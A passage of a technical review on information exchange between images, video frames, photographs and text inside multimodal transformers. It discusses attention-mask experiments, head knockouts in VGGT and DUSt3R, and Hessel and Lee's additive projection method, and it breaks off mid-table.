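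The cosine still measures this only indirectly. The same runs could be used to measure the exchange effect itself, by comparing each picture's vector when its partners are real with its vector when they are noisy. The first picture's vector must be identical in both conditions, which provides a check, and only the other three can contribute to the difference. If pictures 3 and 4 become more alike, both may have drawn on picture 1, rather than picture 4 drawing on picture 3.

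Averaging over tokens can make a small change look large. Suppose every token's vector has a common part with squared length 1 and its own detail with squared length 99, with all the details perpendicular to each other. Two tokens from different pictures then have a cosine of 0.01. Averaging 99 tokens per picture keeps the common part unchanged but shrinks the squared length of the details to 1, so the two averages have a cosine of 0.5. If joint processing doubles the squared length of the common part, the cosine of the averages rises to 0.67, while that of single tokens rises only to about 0.02. The common part need not contain anything about the other pictures' content.

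The noise itself also needs some care. Park and colleagues blend each pixel value $v$ with a random number $u$,

$$v'=(1-\lambda)\,v+\lambda u,$$

and choose $\lambda$ separately for each model and test. For Mantis-Eval they chose 0.8 for the 3B model but 0.3 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. If the cosine comparison used the same settings, the 7B model's "noisy" pictures were still 70% original, which could explain why its average moved so little. Replacing the other pictures with unrelated photographs of the same size would avoid both this problem and the unusual activations that noise can produce.

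The last layer is also an odd place to look for the cause of wrong answers, because no token can attend to these activations any more, so their similarity has no effect on the output. Leakage that changes an answer has to happen in earlier layers.

### Suppressing leakage without losing the comparison

Park and colleagues use the same noise to improve the model's answers. Their method, FOCUS, runs the model once for each picture with noise in all the others, and once with noise in every picture. If $f_k$ are the scores for the next token when only picture $k$ is clean, and $f_{\text{noise}}$ are the scores with no clean picture, the final scores are

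$$f_{\text{final}}=\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left(f_k-\alpha f_{\text{noise}}\right).$$

The subtraction is meant to remove whatever the noise itself contributes.

With pure noise ($\lambda=1$), the combination is additive, since each term depends on only one picture. A sum is enough to decide which of two pictures fits a caption, because each picture can separately raise or lower the score of the answer "first". In this kind of test on Winoground, FOCUS raised Qwen3-VL-32B's score from 54.75 to 70.50. But a sum cannot decide in one step whether two pictures show the same chair.

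The settings that worked best are consistent with this distinction. On Winoground, Park and colleagues chose $\lambda=1$ for five of six models. On MIRB, a test that includes comparison and reasoning across pictures, they chose values between 0.1 and 0.3, which leave most of each picture intact. The gains on MIRB were also much smaller, at most 1.8 points, and one model got slightly worse.

MIRB also gives some idea of what a model loses when the pictures never meet. In one comparison, the model answered the question for each picture separately, and then produced a final answer from these texts and the order of the pictures. Accuracy, in percent, was much lower than with joint processing:

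| Model | Each picture alone | Joint | FOCUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 35.71 | 41.86 | 42.48 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 34.57 | 49.27 | 50.00 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38.18 | 50.53 | 52.30 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 32.82 | 48.02 | 48.85 |

So joint access to the pictures helps, even though it also causes mistakes. But the 12-point loss in Qwen2.5-VL-7B does not all come from missing attention between pictures. When the model answers about each picture separately, it loses any detail that its short text about the picture omits. In a joint run, the model might compare the pictures in the question's tokens, as with documents, without any attention between the pictures' own tokens.

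### Isolated, causal and bidirectional attention

Blocking only the links between pictures separates these possibilities better. Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Mitigating Position Bias of Multi-image Vision-Language Models*, compared three masks, all of which let the text attend to every earlier picture:

| Attention between pictures | First picture attends to second | Second attends to first |
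|---|---|---|
| Isolated | no | no |
| Causal (the usual mask) | no | yes |
| Bidirectional | yes | yes |

Tian and colleagues wanted to explain position bias, a model's tendency to handle pictures better in some positions than in others. They gave models 5 to 20 pictures with one question, such as how many cats there are, and asked for a list of answers, one per picture, so that they could measure accuracy at each position. With 20 pictures, OpenFlamingo scored 36.8% on the first and 50.2% on the last, compared with 34.5% for guessing. The other open models also did best on the last pictures, while GPT-4o did worst on those in the middle.

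Both alternative masks made accuracy more even across positions, and Tian and colleagues conclude that causal attention between images is the main source of the bias. Both masks also lowered accuracy, isolated attention more so. Part of the reduction in bias may therefore be a floor effect, since accuracy that is low at every position can vary less between positions.

Tian and colleagues suggest that isolated attention causes a large loss because the new masks produce activations unlike those in training. This seems a better explanation than a lack of useful exchange between pictures, since each answer in this task depends on a single picture and the model doesn't need to compare them. Full reuse of documents has the same problem.

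Their remedy, SoFA, is a compromise between the causal and the bidirectional mask:

$$M_{\text{soft}}=(1-\sigma)\,M_{\text{causal}}+\sigma\,M_{\text{bidirectional}}.$$

Here the mask multiplies each attention weight by 1 if the link is open and by 0 if it is closed. An earlier picture's links to a later one therefore have a strength of $\sigma$, while links in the other direction keep their full strength. Tian and colleagues apply this in every second layer and choose $\sigma$ for each task with 32 examples. Accuracy rose by 2–3 points on average, and the models depended less on the order of the pictures. On one benchmark, the share of Idefics2's answers that differed between its best and worst orderings fell from 41.6% to 12.4%.

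SoFA may need this tuning. When Park and colleagues rebuilt it from its description, with $\sigma$ fixed at 0.5, it improved only two of six models on MIRB and lowered the accuracy of LLaVA-OneVision-7B from 48.0% to 42.9%. *Looking Back and Forth* (2026) describes a more selective version, which allows attention in both directions only between the most important tokens of different images. With either method, the first image's features can change when a later image changes, so the causal-mask check no longer applies.

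Training a model with a restricted mask removes the problem of unfamiliar activations. In LLaVA-OneVision, Das and colleagues found that picture tokens attend strongly to other pictures in early layers and mostly to their own picture from about the middle of the network. They then fine-tuned the smallest version of the model, with 0.5 billion parameters and 24 layers, varying the layers in which they blocked attention between pictures. The table gives accuracy, in percent, on two tasks that require comparison: naming the type of object that appears in every picture, and naming the type that appears in only a minority of them.

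| Layers without attention between pictures | Common object | Odd one out |
|---|---|---|
| 0–23 (all) | 64.5 | 20.9 |
| 0–11 | 62.5 | 28.8 |
| 12–23 | 68.9 | 50.9 |

In every case, the text could attend to all the pictures, and the model had a chance to adapt to the mask. Compared with blocking all links between pictures, keeping those in the early layers still added 30 points on the odd-one-out task, but only 4 on the common-object task. This is fairly good evidence that exchange between pictures in early layers helps with some comparisons, though it comes from one small model. On counting, the model with no links did about as well as the one with early links (36.1% and 35.8%), as expected for a task that only requires adding up numbers from separate pictures.

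### Heads that compare two pictures

Zhang located the exchange of information between pictures more precisely, in ordinarily trained models. In the task, the first picture has one marked point or shape, the second has four candidates labelled A to D, and the model has to choose the candidate that corresponds to the marked one. Because of the causal mask, either the second picture's tokens must draw on the first picture, or later tokens must compare the two.

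Zhang selected the 32 attention heads in Qwen3-VL-8B through which the candidates attended most strongly to their counterparts in the first picture. In these heads, Zhang kept the total attention that each token of the second picture gives to the first, but spread it evenly over the first picture's tokens. A token could then still receive an average of the first picture through these heads, but not information specific to the matching part. Zhang didn't block the attention to the counterparts because that would also change how much attention goes to everything else.

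| Task | Normal accuracy (%) | Loss with the selected heads (points) | Largest loss with any control set of heads (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies of drawn shapes | 41.2 | 17.2 | 3.6 |
| The same point in two views | 76.2 | 32.2 | 2.4 |
| Matching parts of different objects | 46.6 | 2.2 | 2.0 |

On exact copies, accuracy fell to 24.0%, no better than guessing. The controls included heads that send about as much attention between the pictures as the selected heads do, so the content of the attention matters, not just its amount. InternVL3.5-8B showed a similar pattern. For the first two tasks, this is strong evidence that the second picture's tokens take in specific information from the first picture and that the model uses it.

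The third task, which includes matching the same body part on two different animals, shows similarity without much exchange. By comparing the activations at the marked points directly, Zhang identified the right match 16 percentage points more often than with a probe at the position where the model answers. The two pictures' activations were therefore similar at matching points, but the model made little use of this similarity. Training only the queries and keys of the selected heads, which taught them to compare information already present in the pictures' tokens, raised accuracy from 43.0% to 71.2%.

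### Video frames

A language model receives a video as an ordered series of frames, and many questions about videos depend on changes that no single frame shows. For example, a frame of someone holding a jacket does not show whether the person is putting it on or taking it off.

Kim, Kim and Han (*Map the Flow*, 2025) fine-tuned LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a model trained on single images, to answer questions about videos. The model received eight frames of 144 tokens each. They used only the questions it answered correctly from five tasks in TVBench, a benchmark designed so that static scenes reveal little about the answers. Then they stopped the tokens of each frame from attending to earlier frames, in nine neighbouring layers at a time, and measured the relative change in the probability of the model's answer.

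The probability fell in all five tasks when the block covered early-to-middle layers. The same block had little effect in most tasks in the original image model, so the reliance on links between frames seems to come from training on video rather than from the network's design.

In a second test, Kim and colleagues blocked these links throughout layers 1–16, the first half of the network. Accuracy started at 100% because they had kept only correct answers.

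| Task | Loss of accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Which of two opposite actions takes place | 24.1 |
| Which of two actions comes first | 20.2 |
| In which order two scenes appear | 18.0 |
| In which direction an object moves | 44.8 |
| How many objects are moving at a given moment | 60.8 |

Without the early links, the model sometimes described the opposite of what happened, such as sitting down instead of standing up. It still kept some of its accuracy. The first three tasks have two options each, so guessing would have lowered accuracy by about 50%. Some of the remaining accuracy may come from the question's tokens, which could still attend to all eight frames, and some from clues in single frames.

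Shi, Long and colleagues found that position numbers matter surprisingly little in how a vision-language model identifies the order of frames. When they reversed the position numbers of the frames in Qwen2.5-VL-7B but left the frames in order, the probability of the right answer fell by less than 2%. When they reversed the frames but let each keep its original number, it fell by up to 15.45%. They attribute this to the causal mask, which makes the activations for a closed door differ depending on whether it comes before or after an open one. This is plausible, but Qwen2.5-VL merges neighbouring frames in pairs. If the frames were reversed before this step, the order within each pair would also be reversed, and part of the effect could arise before the language model starts.

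Directly blocking attention between frames had a smaller effect in the same study. Blocking it in five layers at a time lowered the probability of the right answer by at most about 4–6%, with the largest effect near layer 10.

Gou, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on How Video-LLMs Answer Video Questions*, are more sceptical about the importance of links between frames. In all layers of four models with 7 billion parameters, they found that blocking attention between frames lowered accuracy much less than blocking the text's attention to the video. That comparison alone is weak evidence about exchange between frames, because the second block cuts the text off from the video altogether and so has to lower accuracy more. But the first block had only a small effect, which suggests that models can answer many ordinary video questions by reading the frames separately. Much of the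 disagreement with Kim and colleagues probably arises because Gou and colleagues used general benchmarks, while Kim and colleagues chose tasks that depend on time.

Kim and colleagues also tested how well the model performs with only the links that their knockouts had identified as important. They kept attention between frames in layers such as 6–15, attention from the question to the video in roughly layers 6–20, and attention from the answer position to the question in later layers. This left 42% of all links. On all of TVBench, accuracy was 51.2%, compared with 51.5% for the full model and 40.1% when they blocked the same number of links at random. They had used TVBench tasks to help choose the layers, which may have inflated the result, but accuracy on another benchmark, TOMATO, also fell by only one point, from 30.2% to 29.2%. The model evidently doesn't need attention between frames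 in every layer. However, random blocking is an easy baseline to beat, since it can also cut links within the question that any answer requires.

Attention between frames can also contribute to wrong answers. Kim and colleagues examined questions about opposite actions that the model had answered wrongly. For some, blocking attention between frames made the wrong answer less likely, so combining information across frames had apparently produced a false account of the action. For others, the block made the wrong answer even more likely, which suggests that the model had relied on a static clue, such as the presence of a chair, and that attention between frames had made the error less likely.

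## Photographs of one scene in 3D reconstruction models

Models that reconstruct a scene in three dimensions must estimate where the cameras stood relative to each other, which way each one pointed, and the distance to every visible surface. Such a model cannot determine the cameras' relative positions from one photograph alone, whereas a vision-language model can answer many questions about a video from clues in single frames.

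In structure from motion, the traditional method, a program finds distinctive points in each photograph, matches them between photographs, computes the camera positions from the matches, and adjusts positions and points until they fit together. DUSt3R replaces most of these steps with one forward pass of a transformer. For each of two photographs, it produces a pointmap, which assigns a point in space to every pixel. Both pointmaps use the first camera's coordinates.

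With these coordinates, an accurate model has to exchange information between the photographs. If a surface point has the position $X$ relative to the second camera, its position relative to the first is

$$X'=RX+t,$$

where $R$ is the rotation and $t$ the shift between the cameras. Suppose that photograph 2 stays the same, but a photograph from the opposite side of the room replaces photograph 1. $R$ and $t$ change, and so does the correct pointmap for photograph 2. A model that gets it right in both cases must have passed information from the first stream to the second. It is less obvious which layers pass this information, what it consists of, and how much of the similarity between the photographs' activations it explains.

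### DUSt3R and VGGT

DUSt3R first combines information from the two photographs in its decoders, which follow the shared encoder and have 12 blocks each. Every block applies self-attention within its own photograph, cross-attention to the other, and a feed-forward step.

VGGT (Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer) accepts one to several hundred photographs. As *BlazeVGGT* (2026) describes, an existing image encoder, DINOv2, first encodes each photograph independently into tokens. The tokens then pass through 24 frame attention layers, which link tokens within one photograph, alternating with 24 global attention layers, which link all tokens of all photographs. There is no causal mask, so information can travel in both directions.

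Each photograph has five extra tokens, according to *Block-Sparse Global Attention for Efficient Multi-View Geometry Transformers* (2025). One is a camera token, from which a small output network estimates the camera's position and direction. The other four are register tokens, which the network can use to store information about the whole image. The first photograph has its own version of these five tokens, which marks it as the reference.

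Global attention takes a lot of computation. With 200 photographs of 1,000 tokens each, every global layer processes 40 billion pairs of tokens. *GPA-VGGT* (Sung, Kim and Lim, 2026) reports that VGGT takes about 87 seconds for 200 photographs and that its own faster version takes 34. As with stored documents, much of the evidence about information exchange between photographs comes from engineers looking for attention connections they can remove.

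### Semantic and geometric matches

A semantic match joins two patches that show the same kind of thing, such as any two chair legs, while a geometric match joins two that show the same physical point, such as a scratch on one particular leg.

Shared weights can easily produce semantic matches, because an encoder that has learned what chair legs look like will give them all similar vectors. They can also produce some geometric matches. A scratch can distinguish one leg from the others, and so can a red socket behind the leg in both photographs, because attention within each photograph can add information about the socket to the leg's vector. Geometric matching is harder when the legs look alike and their surroundings change with the viewpoint. The relative position and orientation of the two cameras can then determine which leg is the correct match.

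A point in photograph 1 could lie anywhere along a ray from the first camera. In photograph 2 this ray appears as a line, and the matching point must be on it. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the pixel coordinates of the two points, each with a 1 appended, the condition is

$$x_2^{\top}F\,x_1=0,$$

where the $3\times3$ matrix $F$ is called the fundamental matrix. Eight correct matches are normally enough to compute it. The wrong chair leg usually lies off the line, so a few easy matches can rule out errors in the hard ones. But $F$ depends on the positions of both cameras, so an encoder that processes one photograph at a time can't compute it.

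Comparing candidates fails if nothing distinguishes them. In *On Geometric Understanding and Learned Priors in Feed-forward 3D Reconstruction Models*, Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues (2025) rendered scenes with identical, symmetrical objects arranged in a circle. VGGT did fairly well when uneven lighting cast shadows that broke the symmetry. Under symmetrical lighting, both VGGT and the traditional methods failed.

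They also measured both kinds of match by cosine similarity, counting a match as correct if a patch's nearest neighbour in the other photograph was within three patches of the correct position. The semantic test used photographs of different scenes, with pairs such as the left wings of two birds, so no physical point appeared in both. VGGT's early layers were better at semantic matches. In later layers, semantic matching declined and geometric matching improved, after some attention heads had begun to link the same physical points. One would expect this order if exchange between photographs makes their activations more specific, but the order doesn't prove that, because the frame-attention layers in between also change the activations.

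### What the 40% in DUSt3R measures

*Understanding multi-view transformers* (Stary, Gaubil and colleagues, 2025) found a similar change in DUSt3R. For photographs of similar chairs taken from opposite sides, early decoder blocks did not distinguish one armrest from another. Later blocks attended to the armrest that was physically the same.

On 1,000 pairs of rendered indoor views, the proportion of correct matches rose from about 40% at the decoder's input to over 60% after six blocks. Stary and colleagues took the matches from cross-attention. For each patch in the second photograph, they found the patch in the first with the highest attention weight, and counted it as correct if it was within 16 pixels, the width of one patch. They did this for every head and reported the best head in each layer. The 40% therefore doesn't measure the similarity of the encoder's features, so the result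 can't be divided into 40% from shared weights and another 20 points from exchange.

The encoder has no cross-attention, so the first figure presumably comes from the first decoder block. The tokens there have not yet received anything from the other photograph, so all the information behind the 40% comes from processing the photographs separately. But the head is the best of twelve, and it compares tokens through query and key matrices trained for the purpose. Cosine similarity between the encoder's outputs might give a different figure.

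The increase to 60% is also hard to attribute to a single cause. By the sixth block, information has passed between the photographs several times, but each photograph has also gone through more self-attention, and the best head is a different one, with its own matrices. To find out how much the exchange contributed, one could disable cross-attention in the first five blocks and measure the matches in the sixth.

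Attention and similarity are also related, because an attention score is a dot product. *SAF3R* (2026), a method for speeding up these models, compares two sets of patches for a given patch: the ten that a matching head in VGGT's layer 14 attends to most, and the ten whose DINO features are most similar to its own. DINO is an encoder that processes each photograph separately. In the examples shown, the two sets overlap strongly enough that the method uses the precomputed similarities to decide which links to keep. Similarity that arises without exchange between photographs may therefore help determine where exchange takes place. So if matching patches have similar features and attend to each other, the attention is not independent evidence that exchange made them similar.

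### What cross-attention and self-attention do

To follow the reconstruction through DUSt3R, Stary and colleagues trained probes to predict a pointmap from the activations after every step of every decoder block. Each probe receives the activations of one patch at a time, so it cannot compute the relation between patches itself. At the encoder's output, the probes already gave a good estimate of the first photograph's geometry, and this estimate needs no information from the second photograph.

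In the decoder, the first photograph's points stayed mostly in place while the second photograph's points moved. Cross-attention moved some of these, mainly points visible in both photographs, towards matching points in the first. Self-attention then moved the rest of the second photograph's points to fit. In an easy example with a fire hydrant, the rotation between the cameras was correct after one block, while the chairs photographed from opposite sides took several blocks.

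Stary and colleagues also measured the error in the shape of the second pointmap. Self-attention reduced this error by 94% of its value at the decoder's input, whereas cross-attention increased it by 11% and the feed-forward steps by 7%. The increase doesn't mean that cross-attention is harmful or unimportant. Before computing the error, the researchers rotated and shifted the whole pointmap to fit the correct one as closely as possible. This removed any error in how the second photograph is placed relative to the first, which is the part of the task that depends most on exchange between the photographs. If cross-attention moves only some of the points, it also distorts the shape until self-attention moves the others.

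In four self-attention heads of the second decoder block, patches from nearly everywhere in the photograph attended to the same few patches. Stary and colleagues suspected that these few patches might store the relation between the cameras and distribute it to the other patches. When they blocked attention to the five most attended patches in these heads, the pointmap hardly changed, so they concluded that this kind of global information is not crucial to self-attention.

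That is weak evidence, because the only example tested was the fire hydrant, whose rotation was already right after the first block. There may have been little left to distribute by the second block. The knockout also blocked links within the second photograph, so its result isn't evidence of whether the model needs cross-attention.

### Disabling the heads that match

Bratulić and colleagues tested the links between photographs directly in DUSt3R, VGGT and the newer Depth Anything 3. They first looked for the layers in which $F$ becomes recoverable. None of the models had learned to output $F$, so they trained a small probe for each layer. The probe's input was the camera tokens for VGGT and Depth Anything 3, and the average of a decoder block's features for DUSt3R.

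In VGGT, the probe's error dropped sharply at around layers 12–14. Heads that attended to the right patch in the other photograph first appeared just before this drop and were most common in layers 10–16. Depth Anything 3 also had its matching heads in the middle of the network. DUSt3R had matching heads from the early decoder blocks, and $F$ was recoverable from those blocks onward, as one might expect, since its encoder has already processed each photograph thoroughly.

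To find out whether the matching heads contribute to the result, Bratulić and colleagues switched off the attention of selected heads in four ways:

1. The whole head.
2. All its links from one photograph to the other.
3. Its links to the correct patch and the patches around it.
4. Its links to the correct patch only.

They then computed $F$ from the cameras the model predicted and measured approximately how many pixels the true matches lay from their lines. In VGGT and Depth Anything 3, disabling the best matching heads in the middle layers raised this error to a level the researchers consider a complete failure. Disabling four of the 384 heads in VGGT's global layers, all in the same layer, was enough to cause serious damage. Interventions in randomly chosen early or late layers had no significant effect.

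DUSt3R was vulnerable in its early decoder blocks instead. When the researchers disabled whole heads there, or all of those heads' links between photographs, the output often contained no valid camera position. This happened in 72% of cases in the setting they describe in detail.

The second kind of knockout is the most informative about exchange between the photographs, because it leaves the head's links within each photograph intact. The damage it caused is strong evidence that these models rely on information crossing between the photographs in these layers. The evidence that they rely on the matches themselves is slightly weaker, because the control heads were in other layers and a middle layer may be sensitive to any disturbance. A stricter control would stay in the same layer and disable heads that attend to the other photograph but not to the matching patch. Bratulić and colleagues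 acknowledge that the matching heads may have other functions. Blocking only the matching patch did less damage, probably because the patches next to it contain nearly the same information.

### Matches for a covered patch

In another experiment, Bratulić and colleagues covered some patches in one photograph, along with their neighbours. On average, about half the heads still matched the covered patches to the right place in the other photograph. The model's error in the camera geometry rose only slightly, while the error rose clearly for traditional methods that compute the geometry from separately found matches.

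The matching heads can't have recognised the covered points from the pixels of those patches, and the researchers suggest that the model fills in what is missing. DINOv2 learned partly by reconstructing hidden parts of images, so the encoder might infer that a white square covers the middle of a chair leg. This would require no exchange between photographs. Alternatively, VGGT might use the uncovered matches to work out the geometry and infer where the covered point belongs, which would require exchange.

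The match may also depend partly on position. The cameras' directions differed by only 10–25 degrees, so a point often appears in roughly the same part of both photographs. *SAF3R* describes some heads in these models as positional, and a head that attends to the same place in the other photograph would sometimes find the matching patch even if the patch were blank. Moving the second photograph's contents sideways would help test this. In any case, a match in the attention weights does not show that the model has compared two views of the same physical point.

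### Layers where an open route makes little difference

VGGT's global attention links every photograph to every other from the first layer, yet its matching heads mostly appear from layer 10. You, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *RegimeVGGT*, investigated what the earlier links contribute. In one global layer at a time, they randomly permuted the keys of all patch tokens across all photographs, leaving the queries and values in place. A query that would have given most of its attention to the matching chair leg now gives it to a random patch. If $y$ is an output of the model, the effect of the permutation is

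$$\frac{\lVert y_{\text{permuted}}-y\rVert}{\lVert y\rVert}.$$

This has the same form as the exchange effect but measures the final output instead of a stream's activations. You and colleagues computed it for the predicted depths and the predicted cameras, averaging over five permutations, on indoor scenes with at most 16 photographs.

Information can pass between the images in layers 1–10, but permuting the keys in any one of these layers had no measurable effect on either output, so neither output depends measurably on which patch attends to which in that layer. The effect was concentrated in layers 11–18, peaking near layer 14 for depth and layer 15 for the cameras, and was weak in layers 19–24. Two independent studies with different methods thus found nearly the same middle layers to be critical.

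The photographs may still exchange information in the early layers. Permuting the keys by $\pi$ changes a head's output from $\sum_j w_jv_j$ to $\sum_j w_{\pi(j)}v_j$, where $w_j$ are the attention weights and $v_j$ the values. If the weights are all equal, both sums are the average of the values, so the permutation doesn't change the output, even though the head adds an average of all the photographs to every token. You et al. found that attention in the early layers is diffuse. They also left the keys of the camera and register tokens in place, so information could still pass between photographs through those tokens.

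Two other results suggest that the early layers do exchange something useful. When You and colleagues replaced early global attention with frame attention, probes recovered less information about depth and surfaces from the activations, so the researchers kept the global layers in their final design. Sung and colleagues made the same replacement in the first nine global layers, which shifted the activations at the end of those layers by 15.5% of their radius (a measure of how widely they spread). The shift fell to 7.8% when the tokens could also attend to the camera tokens, the register tokens and a few averaged patches from every photograph.

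Some of the shift may be due to dilution, because frame attention removes the other photographs' tokens altogether. But the shifts differed in direction from photograph to photograph, with an average cosine of −0.09 between them. They changed the relations between the photographs, which matters for estimating the cameras relative to each other. A common shift could have left those relations intact.

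Whether the early exchange appears important also depends on how strict the measure is. AVGGT, an earlier method, replaces early global attention with frame attention and uses fewer keys in later layers. The table gives its accuracy on camera poses (positions and directions) for ten photographs of one object, as a score out of 100 that covers errors up to either 3 or 30 degrees.

| Method | Score up to 3° | Score up to 30° |
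|---|---|---|
| VGGT | 57.5 | 91.7 |
| AVGGT, lighter setting | 51.9 | 90.7 |
| GPA-VGGT | 56.9 | 91.6 |

AVGGT loses one point on the lenient score and almost six on the strict score. AVGGT also changes the later layers, so not all of this loss comes from the early ones. On a second set, which consists of video sequences, it loses only 0.1 points even on the strict score. The early exchange seems to matter for precision in some scenes, but not for getting the cameras roughly right.

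### Good depth and bad cameras

The late layers show more clearly that the answer depends on the output. Permuting the keys of any one of layers 19–24 had little effect, so You and colleagues tried leaving out all six global blocks. They report that dense reconstruction, the estimate of the visible surfaces, remained good, but the camera poses became less accurate. They also tried a version in which only camera and register tokens could use information from other photographs in these layers. The scores below use the lenient 30-degree limit on six large scenes, each with 251 to 1,106 photographs.

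| Tokens that global attention updates in layers 19–24 | Camera pose score |
|---|---|
| All | 91.6 |
| Camera and register tokens only | 79.7 |
| None | 63.3 |

If the researchers had measured only the surfaces, they would have concluded that the late exchange was redundant. You et al. attribute the difference to the camera tokens, which need fresh information from the other photographs to correct errors that build up over a long sequence. The intermediate version matched the full model on short sequences but got worse as the number of photographs grew. The researchers suspect that its camera tokens were drawing on patch tokens that were no longer being updated with information from the rest of the scene.

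The poor poses do not necessarily contradict the permutation test, in which even the predicted cameras were fairly insensitive to the late layers. That test used at most 16 photographs, left the keys of the camera and register tokens unchanged, and disturbed only one layer at a time, so the other five could compensate. Leaving out a block also removes its attention within each photograph, not just between photographs, which may explain some of the loss. Replacing the six global layers with frame attention would be a fairer test of the exchange between photographs.

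"Dense reconstruction" can refer to the depths estimated for each photograph or to the point cloud assembled from them. In a further test with 500 photographs, You and colleagues left out the late global blocks of their compressed model and combined the estimated surfaces into one point cloud. The average error in the camera positions rose from 0.40 to 0.99 metres, and the cloud was visibly fragmented. They placed each photograph's depths according to its predicted camera, so even accurate depths could be put in the wrong part of the room.

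A network designed with fewer attention links between photographs may need less exchange between their patches. *VGGT-Ω* (2026), a successor to VGGT, replaces a quarter of the global layers with layers in which only the register tokens of different photographs attend to each other. Frame attention then passes information from the registers to the patches of the same photograph. If only the links between patches of different photographs were blocked in this model, information could still pass between photographs through the registers.

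### Photographs that do not belong to the scene

Photo collections from the internet often include pictures that don't show the scene being reconstructed. Han, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Outlier View Rejection in Visual Geometry Grounded Transformers*, gave VGGT 30 photographs of one landmark together with 10, 30 or 50 from other scenes. At each layer, they measured the attention from one photograph to the others and the similarity of their features. Both measures separated the related photographs from the unrelated ones, more clearly in later layers and most clearly in the last. Feature similarity separated them more than attention did. Han and colleagues describe this as VGGT learning to suppress noise without being trained to.

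The measurements on their own do not show that VGGT suppresses anything, because photographs of one landmark would have more similar features even without exchange. The similarity score is also less specific than it may appear. It averages the cosine over every pair of patches, and if $a_u$ and $b_v$ are the patches' vectors, scaled to length 1, with $n$ patches per photograph, then

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{u,v}a_u\cdot b_v=\bar a\cdot\bar b.$$

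The score is the dot product of the two photographs' average vectors. Shuffling the patches within a photograph would not change the score, so it cannot measure whether matching points have similar features.

Han and colleagues compared VGGT's last layer with the output of its encoder, which processes each photograph separately. Filtering the landmark photographs by the encoder's features gave the same pose errors, to four decimal places, as no filtering. This suggests that the threshold let every photograph through, and another threshold might have worked better. Alternatively, the useful separation might arise only once the model processes the photographs together. To test this, one could block the links between photographs in all global layers and measure the similarity at the last layer again. Any separation that remained would come from the shared weights.

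The attention measurements have a different problem. Low attention to an unrelated photograph in the last layer does not remove information that earlier layers have already taken from it. Han and colleagues observed that the second-to-last layer gave such photographs more attention than usual.

The errors in the output are better evidence of exchange. On the landmark photographs, VGGT's average error in the camera positions rose from 0.307 with 10 unrelated pictures to 0.383 with 50. Dilution may explain some of the increase. When Han and colleagues used the last layer's feature similarity to remove unrelated pictures and ran the model again, the errors fell to 0.264 and 0.266, respectively. Removing the pictures would have made little difference if VGGT had already suppressed them, so the first run evidently makes too little use of the signal in the last layer that identifies them.

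Cosine similarity also misses much of what the activations contain. *What VGGT Knows About Overlap* (Ziliotto, Serafini and colleagues, 2026) uses VGGT's activations to predict whether two indoor photographs show any surface in common. The score measures the overlap between the predicted and true sets of connected pairs, where 1 is perfect. Averaging the cosine similarity over VGGT's layers gave 0.50 with the best threshold, while a small network trained to compare the same activations reached 0.85. The trained network scored only 0.30 when restricted to the first 12 layers. Information about shared surfaces thus becomes much easier to extract in the second half of VGGT, after many layers in which information can pass between the photographs. However, the trained network receives both photographs' activations, so it may do some of the comparison itself.

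## Image and text in one model: exchange and combination

A small network can compare the activations of two photographs, or of an image and a text, after the main model has processed them, so a joint result doesn't require the two inputs to have affected each other. In most vision-language models the question comes after the image, so its tokens can use information from the image. A single attention knockout is usually enough to show that they do. It is harder to find out whether the answer depends on the image and text together or is only the sum of their separate contributions.

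### Removing the interaction from a model

Let $f(t,v)$ be the score that a model gives to a text $t$ with an image $v$. The model is additive if this score is a sum of one contribution from each input, so that a given image raises or lowers it by the same amount whatever the text. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, introduced a way to find the additive part of any trained model, called empirical multimodally-additive function projection (EMAP). It requires no further training:

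1. Run the model on every combination of $N$ texts and $N$ images, including mismatched ones.
2. For each text, average the score over all the images.
3. For each image, average the score over all the texts.
4. Give each real pair the sum of its two averages, minus the overall average.

As a formula,

$$\hat f(t_i,v_i)=\frac1N\sum_j f(t_i,v_j)+\frac1N\sum_j f(t_j,v_i)-\frac1{N^2}\sum_{j,k}f(t_j,v_k).$$

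The subtraction is necessary because both averages include the overall level of the scores. Hessel and Lee prove that no other additive function approximates the original scores with lower squared error over all $N^2$ combinations.

Suppose a model rates how cheerful a social media post is:

| | Photo of a beach | Photo of a car park | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **"Lovely day"** | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
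| **"Awful day"** | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| **Average** | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |

For "Lovely day" with the beach, the projection gives $2.5+2-1.5=3$, which is the original score. It also leaves the other three scores unchanged, because the beach adds one point to either text. Now suppose that the model has to decide whether a caption matches a photograph:

| | Photo of a chair | Photo of a bicycle | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
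| **"A chair"** | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| **"A bicycle"** | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Average** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Every pair now gets $0.5+0.5-0.5=0.5$, and the projection has erased the whole pattern. With two texts and two images, the interaction comes down to a single number,

$$f(t_1,v_1)-f(t_1,v_2)-f(t_2,v_1)+f(t_2,v_2),$$

which is 0 for the cheerfulness scores and 2 for the matching scores.

Whether a model counts as additive depends on the scale of its scores. If two inputs each add 2 to the log-odds of an answer, the four log-odds might be 0, 2, 2 and 4, with no interaction. The corresponding probabilities are 0.50, 0.88, 0.88 and 0.98, and their interaction is −0.28. Hessel and Lee apply the projection to the model's raw scores, before any conversion to probabilities.

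### Seven tasks in 2020

Hessel and Lee first checked that the projection lowers accuracy on a task that requires combining the two inputs. They generated pairs of hidden vectors, used random projections to turn one vector of each pair into an "image" and the other into a "text", and trained models to predict whether the dot product of the hidden vectors was positive. The projection lowered a neural network's accuracy from 99.0% to 53.8%, close to guessing. Hessel and Lee then tested LXMERT, a transformer that first processes text and image regions separately and then uses five layers to process them jointly. They used two sets of questions about images, VQA 2.0 and GQA, which their creators had balanced so that the text alone would not reveal the answer. The projection lowered LXMERT's accuracy from 70.3% to 40.5% on VQA 2.0 and from 60.3% to 41.0% on GQA, about the accuracy of a model that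 receives only the question.

The main experiment used seven tasks, mostly built from social media posts, that nobody had balanced in this way. Hessel and Lee compared a linear model, which is additive by design, with the best of several models that can represent interactions. The measures differ between tasks, but all have a maximum of 100, and higher is better.

| Task | Measure | Linear model | Best interactive model | The same after projection |
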